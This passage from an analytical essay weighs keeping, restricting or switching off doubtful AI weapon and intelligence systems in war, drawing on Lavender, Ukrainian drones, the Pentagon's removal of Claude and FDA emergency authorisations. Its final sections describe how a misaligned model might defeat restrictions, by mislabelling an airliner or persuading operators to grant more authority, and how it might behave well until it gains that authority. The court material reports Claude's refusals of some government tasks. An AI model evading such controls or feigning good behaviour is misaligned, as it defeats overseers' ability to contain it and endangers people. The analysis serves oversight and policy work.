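The argument for keeping a doubtful system running treats the harm of leaving it on as uncertain. According to the officers, however, the army had an estimate of Lavender's errors and accepted them. The benefit was harder to estimate, because nobody can count the attacks prevented by killing junior militants at home. Turning Lavender off would not have disabled a defence against incoming attacks. It would have left the work to human analysts, who were slower, and the officers described heavy pressure to produce more targets than analysts could supply.

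The people wrongly marked, and the families and neighbours who died with them, were Palestinians, while any benefit went to Israelis. An army that gave the two groups equal weight would have needed a much better reason to accept one wrong name in ten, given that each strike could also kill many bystanders.

Later reporting has not established Lavender's error rate. In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call reported that an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by May of that year, when Gaza's health ministry had counted some 53,000 deaths. The military disputed the figures. Even if they are accurate, they cover every kind of attack, not just those that relied on Lavender. The officers who testified described a program that made classification errors and commanders who chose how many to tolerate. Nothing in their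 testimony suggests misalignment.

### Ukraine's trials at the front

Ukraine's situation is closer to the one assumed in the argument, because Russia attacks its cities with drones and missiles night after night. On 7 September 2025 Russia launched more than 800 drones and decoys in a single raid. A defender under repeated attack can't wait for the threat to pass before settling its doubts about AI.

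Before Ukraine's defence ministry buys a new drone, it normally requires the maker to submit technical documents and put the drone through trials. The ministry then assigns a stock number, a step called codification, and admits the drone to service. It has shortened this procedure since the invasion and approves hundreds of Ukrainian designs a year. Volunteers and combat units also supply or modify drones outside the procedure. Little has been published about how the trials examine guidance software, and makers may change that software every few weeks as soldiers report problems.

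Some of the approved systems use AI to recognise targets. In September 2023 the ministry announced it had approved the Saker Scout, a drone whose software can recognise enemy vehicles even under camouflage. A month later its maker told New Scientist that the drone had also carried out some attacks with no human control, though only on a small scale. This is the company's own claim, and Ukrainian officials generally maintain that a person decides on each strike.

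Most AI guidance on Ukrainian attack drones only steers the drone to a target that an operator has picked on a screen. The software follows the target's image over the last stretch of the flight, where jamming often cuts the radio link. In a 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar estimated that this guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Her estimate draws on people who build and use the drones, not on a controlled trial.

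An improvement that large would show up quickly in combat. Suppose the old drones hit 15% of the time and the new ones 75%. Over ten flights, the new drones would score at least five hits about 98% of the time, and the old ones only about 1% of the time. A unit could tell them apart in a day or two, losing one cheap drone with each failure.

Combat shows whether the guidance works, but it is a poor way to detect rare mistakes, such as picking out a civilian van. By the formula used earlier for clean records, a unit would need about 3,000 flights without an attack on the wrong target to show that the rate of such attacks is below 1 in 1,000. The unit would also have to notice these attacks, which is hard when the drone destroys itself and the video link has already failed.

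In July 2025 Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology organisation, began inviting foreign companies to send weapons for trial at the front. The companies train the crews online, and the crews send back reports. Ukraine also gives units points for strikes they can prove on video, and units can spend these points on new equipment. The points scheme gives manufacturers and the ministry a large record of successful strikes. Failed flights and strikes on the wrong target earn no points, so crews have less reason to upload the evidence that a safety reviewer would most want to see.

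Journalists have reported failures, mostly of foreign products. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2024 that American start-ups' drones had performed poorly against Russian jamming. In November 2025 it reported that Altius attack drones, made by the American company Anduril, had crashed or missed so often that Ukraine's security service stopped using them in 2024. Soldiers evidently switch off a system they can see failing. But these were visible failures of reliability, so they provide no evidence about whether crews would act on a suspicion of rarer faults.

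Errors in automated air defence can be more serious because a system might shoot down a friendly aircraft. In 2025 United24, the Ukrainian government's fundraising platform, presented the Sky Sentinel, a gun turret that finds, tracks and fires at drones with very little human involvement. United24 reported that a prototype had shot down four Russian attack drones. Those hits are encouraging, but a success rate can't be calculated without the number of attempts, and the hits are almost no evidence of how often the turret might fire at friendly aircraft. Older systems already carry that danger. Ukraine lost an F-16 fighter in August 2024 while its pilot was helping to repel a Russian raid. A member of parliament said that a Ukrainian Patriot battery had hit it, which the air force did not confirm at the time.

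Ukraine's low evidence bar looks reasonable for a small drone that carries one warhead towards a target an operator has chosen. If the guidance fails, the drone usually misses, as it probably would have without guidance. H is then close to zero, or even negative, so the break-even rule supports fielding the drone on slight evidence. The case is weaker for a turret that chooses what to shoot above a city, because its H is large. The raids make the turret just as urgent, but that urgency raises B for both weapons.

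### The Pentagon's use of Claude after it called Claude a risk

American officials put their doubt in writing. On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In a post quoted in Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), he barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", effective immediately, but wrote that the company would continue to serve the Pentagon, for what became a six-month phase-out.

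In a memo dated 6 March, a day after the formal designation, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. She warned that adversaries could exploit vulnerabilities, with "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter", according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Only Davies could grant an exemption. A unit seeking one had to show that the work was critical to a national security operation and that no viable alternative existed, and had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) reports that exemptions could run past the 180 days "in rare and extraordinary circumstances".

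When the memo reached senior leaders on 9 March, American forces were using Claude in the war with Iran, mainly through Palantir's Maven Smart System. A source told CBS News that Claude's main task was to sift and summarise intelligence reports. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral at a Washington think tank, said the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them, with a person still involved in the decisions. He did not say how much of that work depended on Claude.

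Evidence of the continued use comes from a named official as well as unnamed sources. On 17 March, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, expected it to take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products then in use in Iran operations. Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems at the time.

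### What the courts decided

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. On 8 April, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case.

In their April order, the judges weighed the harm Anthropic would suffer while the designation stayed in force against the harm to the government and the public from suspending it. They did not decide whether the designation was lawful. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces their reasoning. The judges accepted that Anthropic might lose significant sums it could never recover, though they noted signs that the publicity had also helped its business.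 They found that the balance favoured the government because this "relatively contained risk of financial harm" mattered less than the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict".

The judges said a suspension would force the military to prolong its dealings with an unwanted supplier in the middle of a war, although the military was prolonging those dealings by choice. They weighed the burden of keeping Claude but not the loss to the forces if they had to give it up, presumably because neither side had asked the court to protect the forces from that loss. The war counted in favour of removing a system in this case because the court was deferring to the department's wartime judgement. Such deference protects whichever choice officials make, so the war would probably have counted just as heavily in favour of keeping Claude if the Pentagon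 had wanted to keep it and someone had sued to stop it.

On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic. She found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the supply chain risk designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also found that the motive was to punish the company for publicly criticising the government's position in the contract talks (Law360, *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*). Her order stopped the administration from enforcing the measures (CBS News, *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*), but the Pentagon could still reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

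A week later the Pentagon reaffirmed its blacklist of Anthropic, despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, describes the administration as not entirely in agreement about the company.

The appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, then upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority gave three reasons for finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude was a risk.

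- Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that prevent it from doing certain tasks.
- On more than one occasion, these restrictions had stopped Claude from doing something that government users asked for.
- A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a current overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that it would perform as needed.

The majority rejected the retaliation claim. In its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for its opinions on AI policy. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about constrained models "shutting down unexpectedly and thus causing important military operations to fail".

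The two rulings conflict over motive, but the courts also applied different laws. The law in the Washington case defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone will sabotage a product, add an unwanted function or otherwise manipulate it to disrupt its use. That definition concerns what a supplier might do, not how often a model is wrong, so a highly accurate model could meet it if its maker could interfere. Neither court measured how often Claude failed. The refusals that the majority cited are evidence, but they do not establish a rate without the number of requests that Claude carried out.

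### Did the Pentagon believe its own warning?

Taken at face value, the memo and the continued use of Claude show an armed force tolerating a danger it believed to be catastrophic. The exemption rule follows the same logic as the break-even rule, since it lets Claude stay where the fallback is worst and B is therefore highest. The order of removal also suggests real concern. Alper reports that the memo gave priority to removing Claude from nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence, where a fault could do the most damage. Three months earlier, Emil Michael had used missile defence as his example of why the Pentagon needed Claude without limits.

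A phase-out can be rational even if the danger is real. In the invented wartime example, B is 20 lives a day and H is 180. If staff build a replacement that steadily reduces B to zero over 180 days, the break-even probability starts at 10% and falls with B. A defender with a constant 5% suspicion should keep the system for about 95 days, until the replacement is roughly half ready, and then switch it off. A commander can therefore keep a system at first and drop it months later without having changed his mind about the danger.

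The danger the Pentagon tolerated depends on what it feared, and officials named more than one fear. Davies wrote about adversaries exploiting vulnerabilities, while the government's case in court was mainly about Claude refusing a task or stopping. These fears imply very different values of H. If an enemy could use Claude to corrupt target lists, an unsound system might kill many people before anyone noticed. If the worst Claude might do is stop, the forces would temporarily lose the help that they would lose permanently by removing it.

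Suppose, as an invented example, that Claude saves 20 lives a day when it works, and that an unsound version stops without warning on one day in a hundred, causing 30 deaths because staff were relying on it. Over a hundred days, the unsound version saves 1,980 lives and causes 30 deaths, a net 19.5 lives a day more than the fallback saves. H is therefore negative, and suspicion of this fault, however strong, would not justify switching Claude off before a replacement was ready. Continued use is consistent with fearing such a fault, but much less consistent with calling it "catastrophic".

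Judge Lin's ruling offers a simpler explanation, that the label was a punishment and not a safety judgement. If so, the government was not tolerating a danger it believed in, and the case provides no evidence about how much doubt a state at war will accept. Hegseth's post supports this explanation because it cut off contractors' unrelated business at once but left Claude with the forces in combat, which is nearly the reverse of what someone who feared the model would do. The formal designation was narrower, however, and the appeals court noted in April that contractors could still use Claude for other customers.

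The Pentagon's choice of replacement supports the same conclusion. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks. According to Scientific American, OpenAI first accepted the demand for unrestricted use, then hastily added the surveillance limits that Anthropic had wanted. If such limits made a supplier a danger to soldiers, the Pentagon should have objected to OpenAI's too. The comparison is inexact because a limit in a contract differs from one trained into a model, and because the Pentagon and Anthropic also disagreed about autonomous weapons.

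Retaliation does not explain everything. Michael's worry that Claude might refuse in the middle of a fight was specific, and the appeals court found that Claude had refused some government requests. Officials can be angry with a supplier and also be right that depending on it is unwise. Most likely, they had a real concern about who controlled the model, which the talk of catastrophe exaggerated and a quarrel made worse. If so, the doubt the Pentagon tolerated during the war was about whether Claude would obey, not whether its summaries of intelligence were accurate. The memo and the rulings show little sign that accuracy troubled anyone, although it was probably the more important question for people living near a thousand potential targets a day.

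### Replacing Claude in about seven months

Whatever its motive, the Pentagon replaced a system that its forces were using in a war. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also reports him saying that the work on Maven had moved "months ago", so by early summer the software closest to targeting may no longer have used Claude. The Pentagon narrowly missed its own 180-day deadline of 2 September, and it is not clear whether Davies granted exemptions to cover the delay.

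On 11 October, about seven months after the designation, Palantir's chief technology officer Shyam Sankar said in a television interview that Claude had "already been replaced". He claimed that the change had no operational impact (Stan 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

Sankar sells the software that Claude ran in, and Michael led the break with Anthropic, so both had reason to describe the change as painless. One official complained anonymously to Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with Claude. But the official blamed features missing from the Pentagon's general AI platform, such as the ability to build agents, rather than the new models. If the replacement had seriously disrupted operations, signs would probably have emerged by now, although losses of speed or accuracy inside a classified system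 could easily stay hidden.

One premise of the argument for keeping a doubtful system is that the attack will continue before anyone can do anything about the doubt. The speed of the change weakens this premise. In March the Pentagon had no other model on its classified networks and needed more than a month just to begin the change. "No viable alternative" was true then, but by autumn the Pentagon had several because officials had decided to end the lack of alternatives.

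Claude was unusually easy to replace, though. Several companies sell language models that read and summarise reports, and Palantir could use a different one in the same interface. No such market exists for the software that runs a Patriot battery, which has to work with a particular radar and missile. So the seven months are better evidence about office-like work in wartime than about air defence.

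The change also did little to settle whether such models are sound. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's model Grok much faster. He gave no error rates, and the switch does not show that the new models are less likely to misread a report or pursue a goal that nobody intended. Having several suppliers protects the Pentagon if one of them refuses a task or withdraws. It offers less protection against a fault that the models share, and companies train all of them in broadly similar ways.

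## What can a defender do other than keep the system or switch it off?

A defender can often restrict what a doubtful system does instead of leaving it fully on or switching it off. The Pentagon did something similar when it phased out Claude, giving priority to the most dangerous uses.

In the invented wartime example with a 2% suspicion, suppose that war has raised H to 1,800 lives a day. Compared with the fallback, full use is worth (0.98 × 20) − (0.02 × 1,800), or about −16 lives a day, and switching off is worth zero. If commanders can restrict the system to keep 75% of the benefit and only 10% of the harm, restricted use is worth (0.75 × 19.6) − (0.1 × 36), or about 11 lives a day.

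| Expected lives saved a day at a 2% suspicion | H is 180 | H is 1,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Full use | 16.0 | −16.4 |
| Restricted use | 14.3 | 11.1 |
| Switched off | 0 | 0 |

Restriction is not always best. With H at 180, full use saves slightly more lives. In general, let b be the share of the benefit that a restriction keeps and h the share of the harm. Restricted use is the best of the three options when

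(1 − b)B / ((1 − h)H) < p / (1 − p) < bB / (hH).

Restriction is the best choice for some values of p whenever b is greater than h. With H at 1,800, those values run from about 0.3% to 7.7%. The original rule, which switches the system off above 1.1%, gives opposite answers to a commander who cannot decide whether to put p at 1% or 5%. Once restriction is possible, it is the best choice at both values, which matters a good deal when nobody can measure p. The shares of 75% and 10% are assumptions, though, and few real restrictions will come with such figures.

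### Less authority and a smaller area

Air defence commanders already vary how freely their crews may fire. Under "weapons free", crews may shoot at anything they have not identified as friendly, and under "weapons tight", only at what they have identified as hostile. A commander could hold doubtful software to the tighter rule, or bar it from firing into certain airspace. More broadly, a commander can narrow the software's operating environment, its set of targets and how long it acts alone. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggests that whether an autonomous weapon can perform lawfully may depend largely on these three factors.

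The drawback of restricting the software is that it is no longer allowed to engage some incoming weapons. Suppose that a quarter of incoming weapons cross an airliner corridor, and that 90% of the expected accident deaths would happen there. Leaving the corridor to the fallback gives the figures in the example: the software still covers 75% of the weapons, with 10% of the expected accident deaths. An attacker may notice the gap and send more weapons through it, but if nothing else changed, restricted use would still be better than switching the software off until about 82% of the weapons crossed the corridor.

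Restrictions can also fail in practice. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British jet and killed both crew members. The US Army then ordered its batteries off automatic mode, but one unit misunderstood an order and unintentionally turned the mode back on. Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018) reports that an American navy pilot died as a result. A limit that depends on people following orders correctly is least reliable in the confusion of a raid, when defenders need it most. Commanders may also lift a limit deliberately when attacks are heaviest. In the example, they could do so on up to 40% of days before restricted use became worse than switching off. That assumes those days are no more likely than others to expose a fault, which is doubtful.

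### Testing a copy during the war

Besides replaying recorded raids, engineers can feed live radar data to a copy of the software that has no connection to a launcher, and compare its choices with the crew's. They can also add simulated airliners to the data, for more chances to see a mistake that might occur once in years of real use. If the software is new, the older system stays in service during the test, and the state loses only the benefit of fielding the new one sooner. If the software is already in use, the test diverts only some computers and skilled staff from the defence.

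The copy never launches anything, so the test shows whom it would have fired at but not whether it would have hit. The test is also weaker at revealing misalignment, since a model that can detect that it has no launcher may behave differently once it has one. Armed forces have published little about such trials in combat. Testing during an emergency is much better documented in medicine.

### Unproven medicines in an emergency

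Since 2004, American law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise the emergency use of medicines it has not approved. The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017) explains the procedure.

1. A senior official determines that there is an emergency or a significant potential for one. The secretary of defense can do so if American forces face a heightened risk of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack.
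2. The health secretary declares that the circumstances justify emergency use.
3. The FDA checks that the threat can cause a serious or life-threatening disease, that the product "may be effective" against it, that the known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available.
4. The authorisation ends when the declaration does. The FDA can revoke it sooner if the product no longer meets the conditions.

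The law's "may be effective" standard requires less evidence than ordinary approval. The break-even rule likewise lowers the evidence bar when a danger raises B. But the law still requires officials to compare benefit with risk and ask about the fallback, whereas the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements without doing either. The FDA also encourages sponsors to design controlled trials that could run during emergency use.

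On 28 March 2020 the FDA authorised two malaria drugs, chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine, for Covid-19. The evidence was thin and included laboratory studies, a brief report on 100 patients in China and a French study of 20 patients without a randomised control group. Doctors knew the drugs' side effects well from other uses. The FDA restricted the authorisation to hospital patients who weighed at least 50 kilograms and could not join a clinical trial, which limited the risk and kept patients available for trials.

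The FDA revoked the authorisation 79 days later. In its letter and memorandum (FDA, 2020), it cited a randomised trial of 150 patients in which hydroxychloroquine cleared the virus no faster than standard care, and a much larger trial that found no reduction in deaths. Reports of serious heart problems had continued. Patients already taking the drugs could finish their treatment if their doctors thought it necessary.

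This fairly quick correction was possible because other researchers had been running trials all along. But FDA scientists also re-examined the laboratory studies they had relied on in March, and concluded that the authorised doses would probably leave too little drug in the lungs to stop the virus. A more careful review might have caught that at the start. President Trump had repeatedly promoted the drugs, and The Nation Thailand's *FDA revokes emergency authorization for antimalarial drugs touted by Trump* (2020) reports that the authorisation had drawn harsh criticism for putting politics ahead of science.

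The comparison with weapons fails in several ways. Thousands of patients can each provide a separate result within weeks, but air defence batteries that run the same software may all fail together. An enemy also looks for faults in a defence. A patient who takes an unproven drug hopes to benefit and can usually refuse it, while people under an interceptor's flight path may have nothing to gain and no say. Patients lost little when hydroxychloroquine was withdrawn, because it did not work, but switching off a working air defence system lets missiles through. The FDA neither makes nor prescribes the drugs it judges, whereas the Pentagon buys, tests and uses its own weapons.

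### Deciding in advance when to stop

The FDA could revoke the authorisation without inventing a standard because Congress had written the grounds for doing so into law years earlier. A defence ministry could likewise list, before a war, the events that would lead it to restrict a weapon system or switch it off. Reviewers who have just counted the deaths from one shutdown tend to demand more evidence before ordering the next, and written criteria make that change harder to hide.

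A defender could use near misses to decide when to restrict a system or switch it off. In the earlier example, near misses in two consecutive months raised the suspected probability that the system was unsound from 2% to 5.8% and then to 15.5%. With H at 1,800, the commander should restrict the system from the start, keep it restricted after the first near miss and switch it off after the second. Over a year, switching systems off after near misses in two consecutive months would catch 57% of unsound systems and wrongly shut down about 10% of sound ones. Shutting down a sound system that was running under restriction would lead to 15 more deaths a day. A ministry that finds this unacceptable can require a third near miss, but it would then catch fewer unsound systems.

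An enemy who knew the criteria could exploit them, for example by flying a drone that imitates an airliner until the software makes enough mistakes to trigger a shutdown. The ministry can publish the procedure and keep the numbers secret, as long as independent testers and some legislators can see them. It can also let commanders override a criterion during a raid, if they record their reasons and someone outside the chain of command reviews them soon afterwards.

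### Waivers that expire

A defender can allow a system under a waiver that expires, so that officials have to decide again whether to keep using it. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, which would bar autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgement and supervision. The secretary of defense, acting personally, could waive the ban for a particular system for up to a year at a time. The secretary would have to certify that extraordinary circumstances required the waiver and, within five days, tell Congress where and for how long the system would be used and how operators could deactivate it. A less demanding text in the archive of ETO, a research group that tracks AI legislation, would give the secretary 30 days to report waivers of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive. The secretary would have to report each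 waiver's expected duration, but the text sets no maximum.

Slotkin's bill would also require the secretary to certify that the system is no more likely to produce a result "inconsistent with commander intent" than trained people doing the same job under the same conditions. This standard is close to a test of alignment and much clearer than asking whether a system is reliable enough. But it doesn't account for how serious the errors are. A system that errs half as often as a human crew could still be worse if one of its errors affects every battery at once. The standard would also forbid a system that makes slightly more errors than people but stops many more missiles. If an attack leaves 90 seconds to respond, there may be no human performance to compare the system with.

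A waiver that lapses by accident could leave a city undefended, so the default on expiry should probably be restricted use rather than a shutdown. The greater danger is routine renewal. Slotkin's bill does not limit the number of renewals, and even one year is long. In the base example, an unsound system has about a 31% chance of causing the accident in a year, compared with 3% in a month.

Emergency powers over medicine have lasted well beyond the emergency. The American public health emergency for Covid-19 expired in May 2023, but according to FDA's *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19* (2026), authorisations for devices will end only on 26 December 2026. The delay isn't necessarily an abuse, because the authorisations have a separate legal basis and manufacturers needed time to apply for ordinary approval. But it suggests that tying a waiver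 to an emergency is not enough to limit how long the waiver lasts. A ministry could also refuse to renew a waiver until somebody has run the test that the ministry was allowed to skip.

### Independent testers and fuller records

Commanders and suppliers have reasons to believe a system works, so someone else should be able to examine what it did in combat. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, introduced in June, would require the head of the Pentagon's testing office to certify any weapon able to select and attack targets without human supervision. Independent testers would first try to deceive or jam the weapon, and the office would have to retest it after a significant software update or change in its environment. The weapon would also have to record its targeting data, its reasoning and its operators' actions so reviewers could reconstruct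 each engagement.

Keeping records takes little away from a defence, and Israeli commanders learned of the Patriot's clock fault from recorders. Finding people to read the records is harder. Hegseth's cut limited the Pentagon's testing office to 46 staff, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

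Kelly's bill would also create a repository of incidents modelled on aviation safety reporting. Operators could report doubts about a weapon without fear of reprisal. The repository would include cases in which a system selected the wrong target but nobody fired, near misses that ordinary combat records leave out. Alongside the Pentagon's existing log of delays, it would give reviewers evidence about both errors. Reviewers would still need to know what officials believed at the time, so each decision to keep, restrict or stop a system should include an estimate of the harm either way.

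The bill also protects the fallback by requiring regular checks that operators can still identify and engage targets manually. But the certification rule would not cover most air defences, because it applies only to weapons that work without human supervision. Under a separate clause, the bill does not prohibit supervised systems for intercepting incoming threats.

The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee put substantial parts of Kelly's bill into its draft of the annual defence act. The House version would mostly require the Pentagon to revise its own directive. By mid-October the full House had passed its draft, but the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). Congress had already used the previous year's act to order a standard framework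 for assessing the Pentagon's AI models, according to LawAI, a legal research institute.

### Planning for loss of control

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, made a broader case for such measures in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018). He accepted that the United States should seek technological superiority, but argued that superiority is not the same as security, because deterrence discourages attacks but does nothing to prevent accidents. He expected complex and opaque technologies to produce accidents, unforeseen effects and sabotage, and thought nobody could reliably estimate the risk.

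Danzig therefore concentrated on limiting the damage. He wanted the armed forces to plan for accidents as seriously as they plan for attacks, and to design systems that fail less destructively and recover more easily. These measures lower H in the break-even rule, and they help even a defender who cannot estimate p. They have to come early, because he thought that restoring control once a state depends on a technology would be extremely costly and perhaps impossible. In an interview with Breaking Defense, he also recommended using outside teams to look for errors and building in off switches like the one in Stuxnet, a computer worm that its makers set to shut down after a certain time. An interceptor battery could have a similar timer that ends automatic firing unless a commander renews the authorization.

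He placed little faith in keeping a "human in the loop", someone who must approve each attack. Operators see the battle through screens, and if the machine supplies all their information, they are hardly an independent check on it. This objection is strong for missile defence, where crews cannot look outside to check what their screens show. It is a reason to prefer limits that work without an operator's judgement, such as blocked airspace.

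His most demanding proposal was to work with opponents on reporting systems, shared controls and common plans for accidents. A state under attack can expect little such cooperation from its attacker, but it can still arrange to share flight data with neutral neighbours or warn them when an automated battery is active. Rivals can agree on more of these measures before a war begins.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from Apollo Research, applies a similar approach to advanced AI. It grades failures by severity and persistence, from "deviation", which causes harm below the level of a national emergency, to "bounded" and then "strict" loss of control. It recommends limiting where a system is deployed, what tools it can use and what it may do without permission. Apollo Research emphasises that organisations can take these steps today, which is an advantage over waiting for a reliable test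 of alignment.

### Can restrictions contain a misaligned system?

A restriction that works against an unreliable system may not work against a competent one with goals of its own. Unlike faulty software, a misaligned model might look for a way around a block on its airspace, for instance by labelling an airliner as a missile or by persuading operators to give it more authority.

Suppose a misaligned system has a chance x of defeating the restrictions and doing its full harm. In the example with H at 1,800, restricted use is then worth 11.1 − 32.4x lives a day, which is better than switching off until x reaches about 34%. Defenders do not know x, but they can lower it by enforcing the limits outside the model. A separate program with handwritten rules can block launches into a corridor, and disconnecting a cable is safer still. Telling the model to stay within its limits is much weaker, because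 it relies on the alignment that the commander doubts.

Good behaviour under restriction is also poor evidence that the limits can safely be lifted, because a system seeking more authority would have reason to behave well until it got it. Testers should look for the cause of the good behaviour before the system gets more authority, as researchers did when they changed what a model believed about its grader. Until they find it, commanders should keep the system away from weapons whose misuse could do more harm than the raids it is meant to stop.
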